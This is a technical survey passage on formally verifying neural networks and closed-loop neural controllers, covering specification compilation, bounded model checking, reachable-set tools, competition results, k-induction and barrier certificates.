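Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey describe the compiler's algorithm in *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries*. For the car, the translation goes roughly as follows:

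1. The condition that every reading is within 3.25 metres of the middle quantifies over the positions in a list of two readings. The compiler writes out both instances and joins them with "and", which is grounding again. For a 28 × 28 image, a condition on every pixel becomes 784 conditions.
2. The quantifiers over x and y range over real numbers, so the compiler can't write out the instances. It negates the specification and asks for an x and a y that violate it.
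3. It replaces the network call with new variables, z and w for the inputs and u for the output, and records that z = (x + 4)/8 and w = (y + 4)/8.
4. It solves these equations for the original variables, which gives x = 8z − 4 and y = 8w − 4, and substitutes the results. The conditions on the readings become 0.09375 ≤ z ≤ 0.90625 and the same for w. The violation becomes |u + 16z − 8w − 4| ≥ 1.25.
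5. The absolute value leaves two cases, u + 16z − 8w − 4 ≥ 1.25 and u + 16z − 8w − 4 ≤ −1.25. The specification holds if neither has a solution.

*Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier version of the example, without the rescaling, that used a network with over 20,000 nodes. The verifier Marabou proved both cases in about 20 seconds on a laptop.

Solving the equations by ordinary elimination takes on the order of 784³, or about 480 million, operations when there are 784 inputs. The compiler therefore solves for a whole vector at once where it can. In tests with up to 6,000 inputs, its running time grew linearly with the number of inputs. It translated all ten ACAS Xu properties into 42 queries in about half a second.

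The compiler reports an error if it can't solve for one of the original variables. This happens easily when the specification mentions a quantity the network doesn't observe. In the braking example with a standing pedestrian, a network would receive only the reading r = g + e, not the true gap g (at least 2 metres) or the sensor error e (at most 1 metre either way). Driving on is a violation if g < 12. The compiler can replace g with r − e, but then it has no equation left for e.

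An engineer can remove e by hand. For a given reading r, the true gap can be anything from r − 1 to r + 1, and some value in this range is at least 2 and below 12 exactly when 1 ≤ r < 13. The specification therefore requires the network to brake for all of these readings, which a verifier can check with one query about r alone.

A specification that nests "there exists" inside "for all", or the reverse, causes another error. Negating it doesn't help, because ∀x ∃a becomes ∃x ∀a, which still alternates. The 2022 compiler rejected any property that contained both kinds of quantifier. The newer algorithm accepts both kinds side by side, since it can send "some reading makes the car brake" and "every reading below 13 makes the car brake" to the verifier as separate queries. It still rejected nested alternation in August 2026, when Daggitt and colleagues listed detecting alternating quantifiers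 among the compiler's tasks, so that it can give users a useful error message.

### A safe action among five advisories

"For every state there is a safe action" has this nested form. If there are finitely many actions, however, the compiler can write the inner quantifier as an "or" over them, so no alternation arises. After negation, the verifier searches for one state in which every action is unsafe.

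Take an aircraft that will pass an intruder. Let p be its sideways offset from the intruder in metres, with negative numbers to the left. It starts with an offset between −400 and 400, and it must end up at least 200 metres from the intruder but no more than 400, where its corridor ends. "Clear of conflict" leaves the offset unchanged, a weak turn shifts it by 100 metres and a strong turn by 450. The negated specification is

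There is a p in [−400, 400] such that, for each shift c in {0, −100, 100, −450, 450}, either |p + c| < 200 or |p + c| > 400.

The "for each" here stands for five conditions joined by "and", so p is the only variable. The solver can return p = 0, an intruder straight ahead:

| Advisory | Offset afterwards | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | 0 | too close |
| Weak left | −100 | too close |
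| Weak right | 100 | too close |
| Strong left | −450 | outside the corridor |
| Strong right | 450 | outside the corridor |

At p = 300, the aircraft can continue without turning. If strong turns shift the aircraft by 300 metres instead of 450, no solution exists, because a strong right turn works for offsets from 0 to 100, a weak right turn works from 100 to 300, and no turn is needed from 300 to 400. The same holds on the left.

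The query is slow to solve because it covers many combinations of failures. Each advisory can fail in three ways (too close, too far left, too far right), so five advisories give 3⁵ = 243 combinations, most of them contradictory. VNN-LIB allows nested "and" and "or", so all of them fit into one query, but the solver still has to rule them out. If a trained network defines the set of safe states, as in many safety certificates, the query grows further because it contains six copies of that network, one for the current state and one for the state after each advisory.

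This query shows only whether a safe advisory exists. It is a separate and logically easier question whether the controller chooses a safe one. A counterexample to the requirement "if some advisory is safe, the network's advisory is safe" consists of a state and an advisory that is safe in that state, where the network chooses an unsafe one. The state and the safe advisory are both existentially quantified, so the query has no quantifier alternation, even with infinitely many actions.

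### A safe action among infinitely many

Now let the car brake with any strength b from 0 to 1, so that it covers 10(1 − b) metres in the step. The pedestrian stands still. The claim that a safe action always exists is

∀g ≥ 2 ∃b ∈ [0, 1]: g − 10(1 − b) ≥ 2.

No finite list contains every b. The simplest workaround is a witness function, a rule that assigns an action to each state. With b = 1 in every state, the car stands still and the gap stays at g, so the claim follows from a formula with only one quantifier. But a failed witness doesn't disprove the claim. The rule b = 0.9 fails at g = 2.5, where the car moves 1 metre and leaves a gap of 1.5, even though full braking would have been safe. Someone also has to find the witness, often by training a controller, which then becomes part of the query.

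Each file in the VNN-COMP benchmark on safety certificates combines the certificate, the control policy, the constraints and the equations of motion into one network, and the verifier has to check every state in a bounded state space. A violation may mean that the certificate is wrong, or only that the policy is wrong.

Counterexample-guided refinement uses two solvers to check that every state has a safe action. The first looks for a state in which every action on a short list fails. If it finds none, the claim is proven. Otherwise, the second solver looks for an action that is safe in that state. If it finds one, the procedure adds the action to the list and repeats the search. If it finds none, the state refutes the claim. Neither solver has to handle alternating quantifiers.

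Suppose the list contains only b = 0 and the first solver returns g = 11. The second might return b = 0.1, which leaves a gap of exactly 2 metres. The next states could be g = 10.5 and g = 10.25, with responses b = 0.15 and b = 0.175, and the search could continue forever without g falling below 10. If the second solver instead maximizes the remaining gap, it returns b = 1 and the search ends.

A margin guarantees that the search ends. Suppose the states lie in a bounded region, every state has an action that is safe by at least m, and an action's margin changes by at most L per unit of distance between states. If the second solver always returns an action with margin m or more, that action is also safe in all states within m/L. Each new counterexample must therefore be more than m/L from every earlier one, and only finitely many fit into the region. With six state variables and room for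 ten counterexamples along each, the search could still take on the order of a million rounds, and each round makes the first solver's query longer.

The remaining option, quantifier elimination, replaces the formula with an equivalent one that doesn't mention b. For the car, the gap condition requires b ≥ (12 − g)/10. Such a b exists between 0 and 1 exactly when (12 − g)/10 ≤ 1, or g ≥ 2, so the claim is true. If the pedestrian walks 1 metre towards the car, the same calculation gives g ≥ 3. The resulting condition is more informative than a single counterexample because it describes every state in which a safe action exists.

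The computation needed for elimination grows quickly. For linear inequalities, the standard method combines every lower bound on b with every upper bound, so m inequalities can turn into about m²/4, and eliminating the next variable starts from that larger set. If variables are multiplied together, the worst-case running time is doubly exponential in the number of variables. No algorithm works for all formulas that contain sines. A ReLU certificate adds a case for every activation pattern. Elimination is fast mainly in special cases, such as when the action enters linearly and the best choice is at a corner of its allowed range.

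### Requirements that compare two runs

Some requirements concern two runs of the same network. Monotonicity means that a larger input never leads to a smaller output:

∀x ∀x′: x ≤ x′ ⇒ f(x) ≤ f(x′).

Global robustness means that any two inputs within ε of each other have outputs within δ of each other. Local robustness fixes one of the two inputs, for example a particular photograph. Neither requirement alternates quantifiers, but a counterexample to global robustness consists of two inputs, so the query needs two copies of the network.

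In VNN-LIB 2.0, the following query, with the input bounds left out, looks for a case in which ACAS Xu gives "clear of conflict" a worse score because the intruder is further away:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [5])
  (declare-output Y real [5]))
(declare-network g (equal-to f)
  (declare-input U real [5])
  (declare-output V real [5]))
(assert (<= X[0] U[0]))
(assert (and (== X[1] U[1]) (== X[2] U[2])
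             (== X[3] U[3]) (== X[4] U[4])))
(assert (< Y[0] V[0]))
```

Two copies of the network have 600 ReLUs instead of 300, which raises the number of conceivable activation patterns from 2³⁰⁰ to 2⁶⁰⁰. The number of inputs doubles to ten, but because of the four equalities here, only six can vary independently. Vehicle's compiler removes any copy whose input provably equals that of another, because each extra copy can increase the solving time exponentially.

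Bounds also get looser if the verifier treats the copies separately. If a controller's output ranges from −1 to 1 and changes by at most 4 per unit of input, two inputs that differ by 0.1 produce outputs that differ by at most 0.4. But a verifier that uses only the range of each copy must allow for a difference of 2. Before version 2.0, users merged the copies into one file. Roy and colleagues note that this kept solvers from sharing bounds between the copies. Merging also meant that the verified file was not the deployed one. The verifier PyRAT now handles such queries with bounds that track how the inputs and networks are related.

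VNN-COMP 2026 included two benchmarks of this kind, monotonic ACAS Xu with 31 networks and isomorphic ACAS Xu with 50. Each had 50 instances, with time limits averaging about 100 seconds per instance. The organisers had not received descriptions of either benchmark when they wrote their report, but the names suggest that the first compares two runs of one network and the second compares networks with the same layout.

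Both ACAS Xu benchmarks were in the competition's extended track, and neither had a VNN-LIB 1.0 version that tools could use instead. On each of the track's six benchmarks, the tool with the most points scored 100 and the others scored in proportion. α,β-CROWN scored 600 in total, so no tool beat it on either ACAS Xu benchmark, though it may not have solved every instance. Vibecheck scored 574 in total, so it must have scored at least 174 of the 200 available on these two.

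CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, listed only these two of the six benchmarks and scored 158, an average of 79 per benchmark. On the ordinary ACAS Xu benchmark, which has one network per query, it scored 98.9. The extended track ranks only six tools, compared with thirteen in the regular track.

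## Searching for violations within a fixed number of steps

A query with two copies of a network can compare two runs, and one with k copies can follow a single run for k steps if the environment model uses each copy's output to determine the next copy's input. Bounded model checking searches such a chain for a violation. Biere, Clarke and colleagues introduced the method in 1999, long before anyone applied it to neural networks. Model checkers at the time stored sets of states in data structures that could outgrow the computer's memory. Biere and colleagues replaced these with the kind of search SAT solvers use, which found counterexamples much faster.

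### Writing out the steps

Let I(s) mean that the loop can start in state s, and B(s) that s is unsafe. A violation within k steps exists exactly when this formula is true:

∃s₀ … ∃sₖ: I(s₀) ∧ s₁ = f(s₀, π(s₀)) ∧ … ∧ sₖ = f(sₖ₋₁, π(sₖ₋₁)) ∧ (B(s₀) ∨ … ∨ B(sₖ)).

If the environment can vary, for example through wind or sensor errors, each step gets its own variables for these.

In the earlier example of the vehicle and the standing pedestrian, the vehicle brakes if it measures a gap of 12 metres or less and otherwise covers 10 metres per step. The sensor errs by at most 1 metre, and the gap must stay at least 2 metres. If the vehicle starts 30 to 32 metres away, the gap is 20 to 22 metres after one step and 10 to 12 metres after two, so the search finds nothing for k = 1 and k = 2. For k = 3 it finds a counterexample with a starting gap of 31.5 metres and a sensor error of 1 metre in the third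 step. At the start of that step the gap is 11.5 metres, but the sensor reads 12.5 and the vehicle drives on, which reduces the gap to 1.5 metres. Because the search tries smaller values of k first, this counterexample is as short as possible.

If we raise the braking threshold to 13 metres, the vehicle always brakes in the third step and never moves again. The search finds no violation for any k, but it cannot detect that none exists, so it goes on to the next k. According to lecture slides from TU Graz (2022), the method can prove correctness only if we know the largest k we need to check.

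### Every step adds a copy of the network

If a network has n ReLUs, k copies of it have up to 2^(k·n) activation patterns. For an ACAS Xu network with 300 ReLUs, the ten copies needed for ten steps contain 3,000 ReLUs. Most of the patterns are impossible, but the solver has to rule them out. This gets harder with each step, because the inputs to a later copy are constrained only through all the earlier steps.

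Rewriting the chain as one network doesn't avoid the problem, because the network gets deeper with every step. *BernBRS* (2026) does this rewriting without approximation for environments where each step is linear plus a constant offset. Extra neurons in each layer carry the state past the controller. A controller with three hidden layers adds four layers per step, so ten steps produce forty layers.

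The environment can make checking as difficult as the network does. In 2015, Scheibler, Winterer and colleagues, in *Towards Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, applied bounded model checking to a cart that balances a pole by moving left and right on a rail. A network reads the position and speed of the cart and the angle and angular speed of the pole, and returns the force on the cart. Each step lasts 20 milliseconds. To approximate the equations of motion, they divided each step into ten smaller ones, which produced more than 400 constraints. They gave these to iSAT3, an SMT solver that can handle sines and exponentials by narrowing the range of each variable.

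Within 15 minutes, iSAT3 could check at most three steps, or 0.06 seconds of balancing. The researchers then added functions to the solver that compute a whole step at once, so it had to track only five quantities per step. It could then compute which states the cart can reach over 500 steps, or ten seconds of balancing, in 75 seconds. But rounding widened the ranges so much over that many steps that the solver needed numbers with 1,024 binary digits. For the harder question of whether the cart can reach one particular set of states, the longest test had ten steps. Scheibler and colleagues concluded that their method could handle only small depths and very basic safety properties.

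### Congestion control, video streaming and job scheduling

*Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak et al., 2021) studies controllers that are easier to unroll. Many networks that manage computer systems are small and take a few meaningful measurements as input instead of camera images. The paper's tool, whiRL, joins k copies of such a network into one and passes the query to the verifier Marabou.

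The whiRL study covers three controllers. Aurora sets the rate at which a computer sends data over the internet, Pensieve chooses the resolution of the next four seconds of a video, and DeepRM assigns jobs to the machines of a computing cluster. A state is everything the neural network receives as input. For Aurora, this is the last ten measurements of each of three quantities. In each step, a new measurement of each quantity replaces the oldest one and may take any value. If whiRL finds no violation, none exists within k steps. But because the model allows sequences of measurements that a real connection could never produce, a counterexample may be impossible in practice.

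Some requirements are that the controller must eventually do something. A finite run can refute such a requirement only if it returns to an earlier state, because the system can then repeat that cycle forever. whiRL therefore searches for k states that form a cycle in which the desired action never occurs. This doesn't work for Pensieve because its input includes the number of video segments left, which always falls, so no state recurs. The researchers instead required Pensieve to take the desired action within k steps.

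| Controller | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | In excellent conditions, eventually change the sending rate | no violation up to k = 10 |
| Aurora | In excellent conditions, eventually raise the rate | violated at k = 2 |
| Aurora | When at least half the packets get lost, lower the rate | violated at k = 1 |
| Aurora | When such losses persist, eventually lower the rate | no violation up to k = 8 |
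| Pensieve | When downloads are fast, eventually leave the lowest resolution | violated for every k from 2 to 8 |
| Pensieve | When downloads are slow, eventually choose the lowest resolution | no violation for k from 2 to 8 |
| DeepRM | When the cluster is full and small jobs are waiting, start nothing | violated at k = 1 |
| DeepRM | When the cluster is full and large jobs are waiting, start nothing | violated at k = 1 |

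In one counterexample, Aurora keeps lowering its rate on a perfect connection until it reaches the minimum, and stays there. In another, Pensieve downloads all but the first segment of a short video in the lowest resolution, although segments arrive faster than they play. whiRL also checked two further requirements that DeepRM start a job when there is room for it. It proved one and refuted the other, but the paper's numbering and description are inconsistent about which.

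Extra steps slowed the search most clearly for Aurora's last requirement. Queries took seconds for k up to 3, minutes for k = 4 to 6, and hours for k = 7 and 8, and did not finish within 24 hours for k = 9. A requirement about a single decision, such as lowering the rate when losses are high, needs only k = 1. Aurora may start in any state, so a proof for one step would have covered every later step.

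The counterexamples apply to modified versions of the three systems. Eliyahu and colleagues replaced Aurora's smooth activation functions with ReLUs and retrained it, and they made Pensieve and DeepRM choose actions without randomness. They note that some of the original systems also have fixed rules that override the network when its output makes no sense. When they repeated the checks during Aurora's training, the requirements that the finished network satisfied already held after the first of seven training episodes, and the others never held. They suspect that the reward penalised some mistakes heavily and others hardly at all, in which case longer training would not have helped. A later version, whiRL 2.0, adds k-induction to cover unlimited time.

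### Why a fixed horizon makes the problem decidable

*Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2020) proves that no algorithm can decide, for every ReLU network in a piecewise-linear environment, whether the closed loop of network and environment eventually reaches a given set of states. This is true even if the loop has only one starting state and the environment is deterministic.

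The proof builds a loop that imitates a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Two real numbers store the tape to the left and right of the machine's current position. For example, if the symbols to the right are 1, 2, 0, 1, they are stored as 0.1201. To move one place to the right, the loop removes the first digit by computing 10 × 0.1201 − 1 = 0.201. This operation is linear once the first digit is known, so a piecewise-linear function can carry it out. The loop reaches a state marked "accepting" exactly when the machine halts, and no algorithm can decide whether every machine halts. Almost all of the computation can take place in either the environment or the network.

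This loop has only one run, so deciding whether it never reaches the accepting state is equivalent to deciding whether it eventually does. Therefore, no algorithm can decide safety over unlimited time either. The proof requires numbers with unlimited digits. A controller and environment that compute with 32-bit numbers have finitely many states, so a run must eventually return to an earlier state, but with six state variables this could take up to 2¹⁹² steps.

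With a horizon of k steps, the formula has a fixed number of variables and a finite number of cases. Akintunde and colleagues give each ReLU a variable δ that is either 0 or 1. If the ReLU's input x lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, its output y satisfies

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u·δ, y ≤ x − l·(1 − δ).

For δ = 1 these inequalities force y to equal x, and for δ = 0 they force y to be 0. Similar variables select one of the environment's possible reactions at each step. Once all of these variables have values, only linear inequalities remain, and a linear solver can determine whether they have a solution. There are finitely many ways to choose the values, so trying them all always gives an answer. Problems that combine linear inequalities with such yes-or-no variables are called mixed-integer linear programs.

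This argument requires the environment to be piecewise linear. The equations for the cart and its pole contain sines and cosines, so even for a short run, iSAT3 may stop with a small box of values that might or might not contain a violation.

Akintunde and colleagues write their specifications in a bounded fragment of computation tree logic (CTL), which describes branching futures. AXᵏ φ means that φ holds after k steps however the environment reacts, and EXᵏ φ means that φ holds after k steps for at least one sequence of reactions. Engineers can nest these operators, so AX² EX³ φ means that whatever happens in the next two steps, some sequence of reactions makes φ true three steps later.

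Verifying such specifications is in coNEXPTIME, which means every violation has evidence of at most exponential length that a computer can check in exponential time. The problem is also PSPACE-hard, or at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with polynomial memory. Bounded safety, which requires every state in the first k steps to be safe, is only coNP-complete, because one starting state and one path are enough to show a violation. Finding a violation within k steps is therefore in the same complexity class as finding one for a single network, though the query is about k times as large.

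The researchers tested their method on VerticalCAS, which advises a pilot once a second whether to climb or descend. The aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above an intruder and descends towards it, and the two must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically. For most advisories, the model lets the pilot choose among three accelerations, so there are up to 3ᵏ sequences of choices to check over k steps. With an initial descent of 19.5 feet per second, the aircraft stayed safe at every step up to the sixth, whichever of these accelerations the pilot chose. With eight parallel processes, the check took 0.6 seconds for the first step, 40 seconds for the fourth and 797 seconds for the sixth. A single large program covering all the sequences reached the two-hour time limit at the fourth step.

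With an initial descent of 22.5 feet per second, the program found a violation at the third step. Every second, VerticalCAS advised the pilot to climb, but the pilot chose the gentlest acceleration allowed, and the separation shrank to 97.7 feet.

*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) extends this line of work to networks with memory and to some specifications without a time limit. This is consistent with the undecidability result, which rules out only a method that works for every system.

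### Following sets of states

Reachable-set methods follow all runs at once. They compute a set containing every state the loop can be in after one step, apply the next step to that whole set, and repeat up to the horizon. If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, the loop is safe up to the horizon.

Exact sets soon become too complicated. In *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026), the complexity of the exact description grows in proportion to the number of undecided ReLUs over all steps. Tools therefore enclose each set in a simpler shape, such as a box. The enclosure also contains states that the loop can never reach, and the next step starts from those states too.

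Suppose a controller halves the state x in each step by adding u = −x/2, and x starts between −1 and 1. After one step, x is between −0.5 and 0.5. A tool that bounds x and u separately loses the information that u depends on x, so it adds the range [−1, 1] to the range [−0.5, 0.5] and gets [−1.5, 1.5]. After ten steps, the true range is about ±0.001, but the computed range is about ±58.

Boxes cause a similar error when a system rotates. If a square turns by 45 degrees, the smallest upright square around it has sides 1.41 times as long. If each new square is turned and enclosed in the same way, the sides are 32 times as long after ten turns, although the true set has kept its size. This growth is called the wrapping effect. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) describes how it made errors compound rapidly when researchers combined separate analyses of the network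 and the environment.

A tool can avoid some of this by expressing every later state in terms of the starting state. In the halving example, it would record that x₁ = x₀/2 and x₂ = x₀/4, so the range would shrink as it should. The tool can also divide the starting states into smaller boxes and follow each one separately, but the number of boxes grows quickly with the number of state variables.

Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) compare the two families of methods in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*. Propagating sets usually works for systems with more state variables, but it is less precise than encodings such as mixed-integer programs, which take far more computing time. Their algorithm combines forward analysis with backward analysis, which starts from the unsafe states and computes which earlier states could lead to them. If none of these earlier states is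 a starting state, the loop is safe up to the horizon.

### The 2026 competition for closed loops

In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) describe how four tools based on reachable sets performed on the twelve closed-loop benchmarks of ARCH-COMP. Every specification has a horizon between 0.4 and 40 seconds, and the starting states form a box that is usually small. For example, a car model starts within a 0.05 by 0.05 square. No network has more than a thousand neurons.

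The table gives computing times for three of the tools on seven of the problems. "Smaller box" means that the tool succeeded only after the researchers reduced the set of starting states.

| Problem | Horizon | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 5 s | 50 | proved, 3 s | proved, 3 s | proved, 0.5 s |
| Airplane | 2 s | 20 | refuted, 7 s | refuted, 6 s | refuted, 2 s |
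| Robot navigation, standard training | 6 s | 30 | proved, 412 s | proved, 135 s | not proved |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 6 s | 30 | proved, 2 s | proved, 22 s | proved, 8 s |
| Quadrotor | 5 s | 50 | proved, 33 s | proved, 3,466 s | smaller box, 10 s |
| Cart and pole | 10 s | 500 | smaller box, 227 s | not proved | not proved |
| Spacecraft docking | 40 s | 40 | not proved | not proved | smaller box, 7 s |

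Reducing the box can greatly change the result. JuliaReach's box for the quadrotor is 1% as wide as the original in each of six variables, so it covers a trillionth of the original volume. CORA's box for the cart and pole is 40% as wide in each of four variables, which leaves less than 3% of the volume. CROWN-Reach divided the quadrotor's full box into 1,024 parts and proved the specification for the whole box.

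The two navigation controllers perform the same task with networks of the same size. One was trained robustly, on sets of possible states instead of single points, and CORA needed 2 seconds for that controller and 412 for the other. Engineers who can still change the controller may therefore gain more from training it to be easier to verify than from using a better verifier.

In the docking problem, a spacecraft approaches another and must keep below a speed limit that falls as the distance shrinks. Simulated runs stay well-behaved, but the reachable set that CORA computes explodes over time. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the curved speed limit, but CORA's set grows before the tool compares it with the limit, so the curve can't be the whole explanation. The highest starting speed, 0.396, is also so close to the limit at the nearest starting point, 0.403, that even a slight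 overestimate of the speed makes a proof impossible. JuliaReach succeeded when the researchers halved the range of starting speeds in each direction.

VerticalCAS is also one of the benchmarks, with the same starting positions as in Akintunde and colleagues' tests but ten steps instead of six. The specification requires safety for all of the pilot's possible choices. Tools that couldn't handle all of them efficiently were allowed to fix one rule for the pilot, either always taking the middle acceleration or always taking the one that brings the aircraft closer to the intruder. CORA and CROWN-Reach obtained the same results, each in less than half a second:

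| Initial climb rate (feet per second) | Middle acceleration | Acceleration towards the intruder |
|---|---|---|
| −19.5 | proved | proved |
| −22.5 | proved | refuted |
| −25.5 | refuted | refuted |
| −28.5 | refuted | refuted |

At −22.5, the specification provably holds for a pilot who always takes the middle option, but other choices can violate it. Even at −19.5, the two proofs cover only two of the possible sequences of choices. The acceleration that looks worst now might prompt a stronger advisory a second later and so be safer than a milder one. Akintunde and colleagues' slower method covers every sequence, but only up to the sixth step.

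Sasaki and colleagues report that the returning tools proved and refuted essentially the same instances as in 2025, though JuliaReach became several times faster on some. Progress since then has come from CLIPPER, a tool outside the competition presented by Akinwande and colleagues. It joins all the steps into one graph and applies branch and bound to it, splitting both undecided ReLUs and the ranges of states at intermediate steps. In tests on discrete-time versions of 12 instances from the 2025 competition, CLIPPER proved six of the eight specifications that hold and computed reachable sets for the four instances whose specifications fail. On the car model it took 79 seconds, while two tools based on mixed-integer programs took 3,941 and 16,348 seconds. No tool in the comparison solved the quadrotor or docking problem.

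Akinwande and colleagues replaced the continuous equations of motion with a single straight-line update per time step, which changed some of the results. Three specifications that CORA proved for continuous motion, one for a pendulum and two for a cart on a spring, fail in this version. The fourth competition tool, immrax, refuted the pendulum specification for a different reason. It models the network as adjusting its output continuously, while the other three tools, which all proved the specification, model it as doing so every 0.05 seconds.

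## From bounded runs to all time

Bounded model checking never finishes on the vehicle that brakes at a measured gap of 13 metres or less, but comparing the sets of reachable states proves in three steps that the vehicle is safe for all time. After two steps the gap is 10 to 12 metres. The vehicle brakes in the third step, so the gap is still 10 to 12 metres and the step adds no new states. Since the possible next states depend only on the current one, no later step can add any either.

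### How many steps are enough

A completeness threshold is a number k such that, if a loop can violate its specification, it can do so within k steps. A bounded search that covers k steps and finds no violation therefore proves that the loop never violates its specification. A loop with N states has a threshold of N − 1, because a shortest violating run never visits the same state twice. For example, 11 steps are enough for a traffic light with 12 states.

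Counting doesn't help when the state contains real numbers. Suppose a robot moves forward 1 millimetre per step and must stay within 10 metres of its starting point. A search of 10,000 steps finds no violation, but the robot violates the specification at step 10,001. At half the speed, it does so at step 20,001. Every loop does have a threshold, which is the length of its shortest violation, or 0 if it has none. But finding this number is as hard as verifying the loop. If an algorithm could compute a threshold for every piecewise-linear loop with a ReLU network, bounded model checking could decide safety over unlimited time, which Akintunde and colleagues proved impossible.

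Comparing reachable sets works only if the sets stop growing after finitely many steps. Take a system with one number s that starts at 0 and changes to (s + 1)/2 at each step, with the specification s ≤ 1. The values 0, 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on never exceed 1, but each is new, so the comparison never ends. Induction proves the specification because s ≤ 1 is true at the start, and if s ≤ 1, then (s + 1)/2 ≤ 1 as well. A solver can check both facts with finite queries, and together they prove that the specification holds at every step.

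### k safe states in a row

Ordinary induction fails on many true specifications. Consider a system with two numbers that swaps them at every step:

(x, y) → (y, x).

A system that starts at (x, y) = (0, 1) and swaps x and y at each step only alternates between (0, 1) and (1, 0), so it always satisfies the specification x ≤ 1. But when we ask a solver for a state with x ≤ 1 whose successor has x > 1, it can return (1, 5), which leads to (5, 1). The system never reaches (1, 5), but the query doesn't exclude it.

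k-induction makes the second query harder to satisfy. It consists of two checks:

- **Base case:** the first k states of every run are safe.
- **Step case:** no k safe states in a row, starting from any state at all, lead to an unsafe one.

If both checks succeed, no run can violate the specification. One check rules out a first violation among the first k states, and the other rules out a later one, which would have to come right after k safe states.

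For the swapping system, k = 2 is enough. The base case covers (0, 1) and (1, 0), which are both safe. In the step case, the run is (x, y), (y, x), (x, y). The first two states are safe, so x ≤ 1 and y ≤ 1. The third is unsafe only if x > 1, which contradicts x ≤ 1. The state (1, 5) no longer gives a counterexample to the step case because its successor (5, 1) is unsafe.

With a learned controller, the step case needs k copies of the network. It can also be harder to solve than a bounded search of the same length, because the run does not have to start in an initial state.

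Some true specifications fail the step case for every k. Let x be a robot's position and y its speed, so that each step takes (x, y) to (x + y, y). The specification is x ≤ 1. The robot starts at rest at (0, 0) and never moves, so it is safe. But for k = 11 the solver can choose a speed of 0.1, which gives the 11 safe positions 0, 0.1, …, 1 and then 1.1. For a larger k it chooses a lower speed. If a system has finitely many states and the specification is true, requiring the k states to be distinct makes the step case succeed for some k. In the robot example the states are already distinct, so this requirement doesn't rule out the counterexamples.

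The missing fact is that the speed y is never positive. The stronger claim "x ≤ 1 and y ≤ 0" is an inductive invariant, since it is true at the start and every step preserves it (x + y ≤ x). A successful k-induction also yields an invariant, the set of states from which every run is safe for its first k states, counting the starting state. For the swapping system with k = 2, these are the states with x ≤ 1 and y ≤ 1.

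### What whiRL 2.0 could prove

*Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) added k-induction to whiRL, the tool that had searched for violations by Aurora, Pensieve and DeepRM. whiRL 2.0 first runs a bounded search, which can refute a requirement, and then a k-induction query, which can prove it. If the search finds no violation and the query finds no proof, it raises k by 1.

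For an "eventually" requirement, the earlier tool looked for cycles in which the controller never takes the desired action. Even if there are no short cycles, there may be a longer one. The new query leaves out both the cycle and the starting state. With T for a possible transition and G for a state in which the controller takes the desired action, it is

∃s₁ … ∃sₖ: T(s₁, s₂) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ ¬G(s₁) ∧ … ∧ ¬G(sₖ).

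If this has no solution, the controller takes the action at least once in any k consecutive states, which is more than "eventually" requires. If it has a solution, the requirement may still hold, since the controller might take the action one step later.

whiRL 2.0 proved for runs of any length that Aurora eventually lowers its sending rate when heavy losses persist, which the earlier tool could check only up to k = 8. The proof used k = 5 and took about 4.5 hours. It also proved a second "eventually" requirement, about excellent network conditions, with k = 2 in a few seconds. For Pensieve, it proved with k = 1 that slow downloads lead to a lower resolution before the video ends. This took about 20 minutes and assumes that each four-second segment takes between 4 and 15 seconds to download. Pensieve's runs are finite, so Amir and colleagues treat this as a safety property.

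Amir and colleagues describe the result about excellent conditions as a proof that Aurora eventually raises its rate, but Eliyahu and colleagues had found a counterexample to that requirement at k = 2. The proof may instead concern the weaker requirement that Aurora eventually change its rate, for which they had found no counterexample. Another reason for caution is that *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Yang, Zheng and Chen, 2024) reports that whiRL's developers confirmed a mistake in the encoding of an Aurora property.

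whiRL 2.0 also searches for facts about single decisions, which then hold at every step. A binary search over the network's output found a limit on how much Aurora can wrongly lower its rate in one decision when conditions are excellent. A similar search found how high the measured ratios of data sent to data received must be for Aurora always to slow down. The user chooses which quantity to vary, and each search took seconds.

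The researchers trained several copies of Aurora to about the same average reward, but these limits revealed that the copies behaved differently on unfamiliar inputs. Some failed to slow down only when the highest recent ratio was at least twice the lowest. For others, the failure depended on the size of the ratios themselves.

For the job scheduler DeepRM, whiRL 2.0 did not constrain the cluster's current use. It proved that whenever the queue contains identical jobs, DeepRM prefers starting the second job to waiting, even if the cluster is full. The violations the earlier tool had found were therefore typical of DeepRM.

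### Barrier certificates and Lyapunov functions

When the state contains real numbers, an invariant is often a region with a complicated boundary. A barrier certificate describes such a region with a function B that gives each state a number. With F(s) for the state that follows s in the closed loop, the conditions are:

- B(s) ≤ 0 for every starting state s.
- B(s) > 0 for every unsafe state s.
- B(F(s)) ≤ B(s) for every state s with B(s) ≤ 0.

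A run starts with B at or below 0, and B never increases, so the run can't reach an unsafe state. The third condition covers only one step, so the query contains a single copy of the controller, however long the loop runs.

For the robot that starts at rest, B(x, y) = max(x − 1, y) works. It is 0 at the start and positive wherever x > 1. If B ≤ 0, then y ≤ 0, so a step leaves y unchanged and can't increase x.

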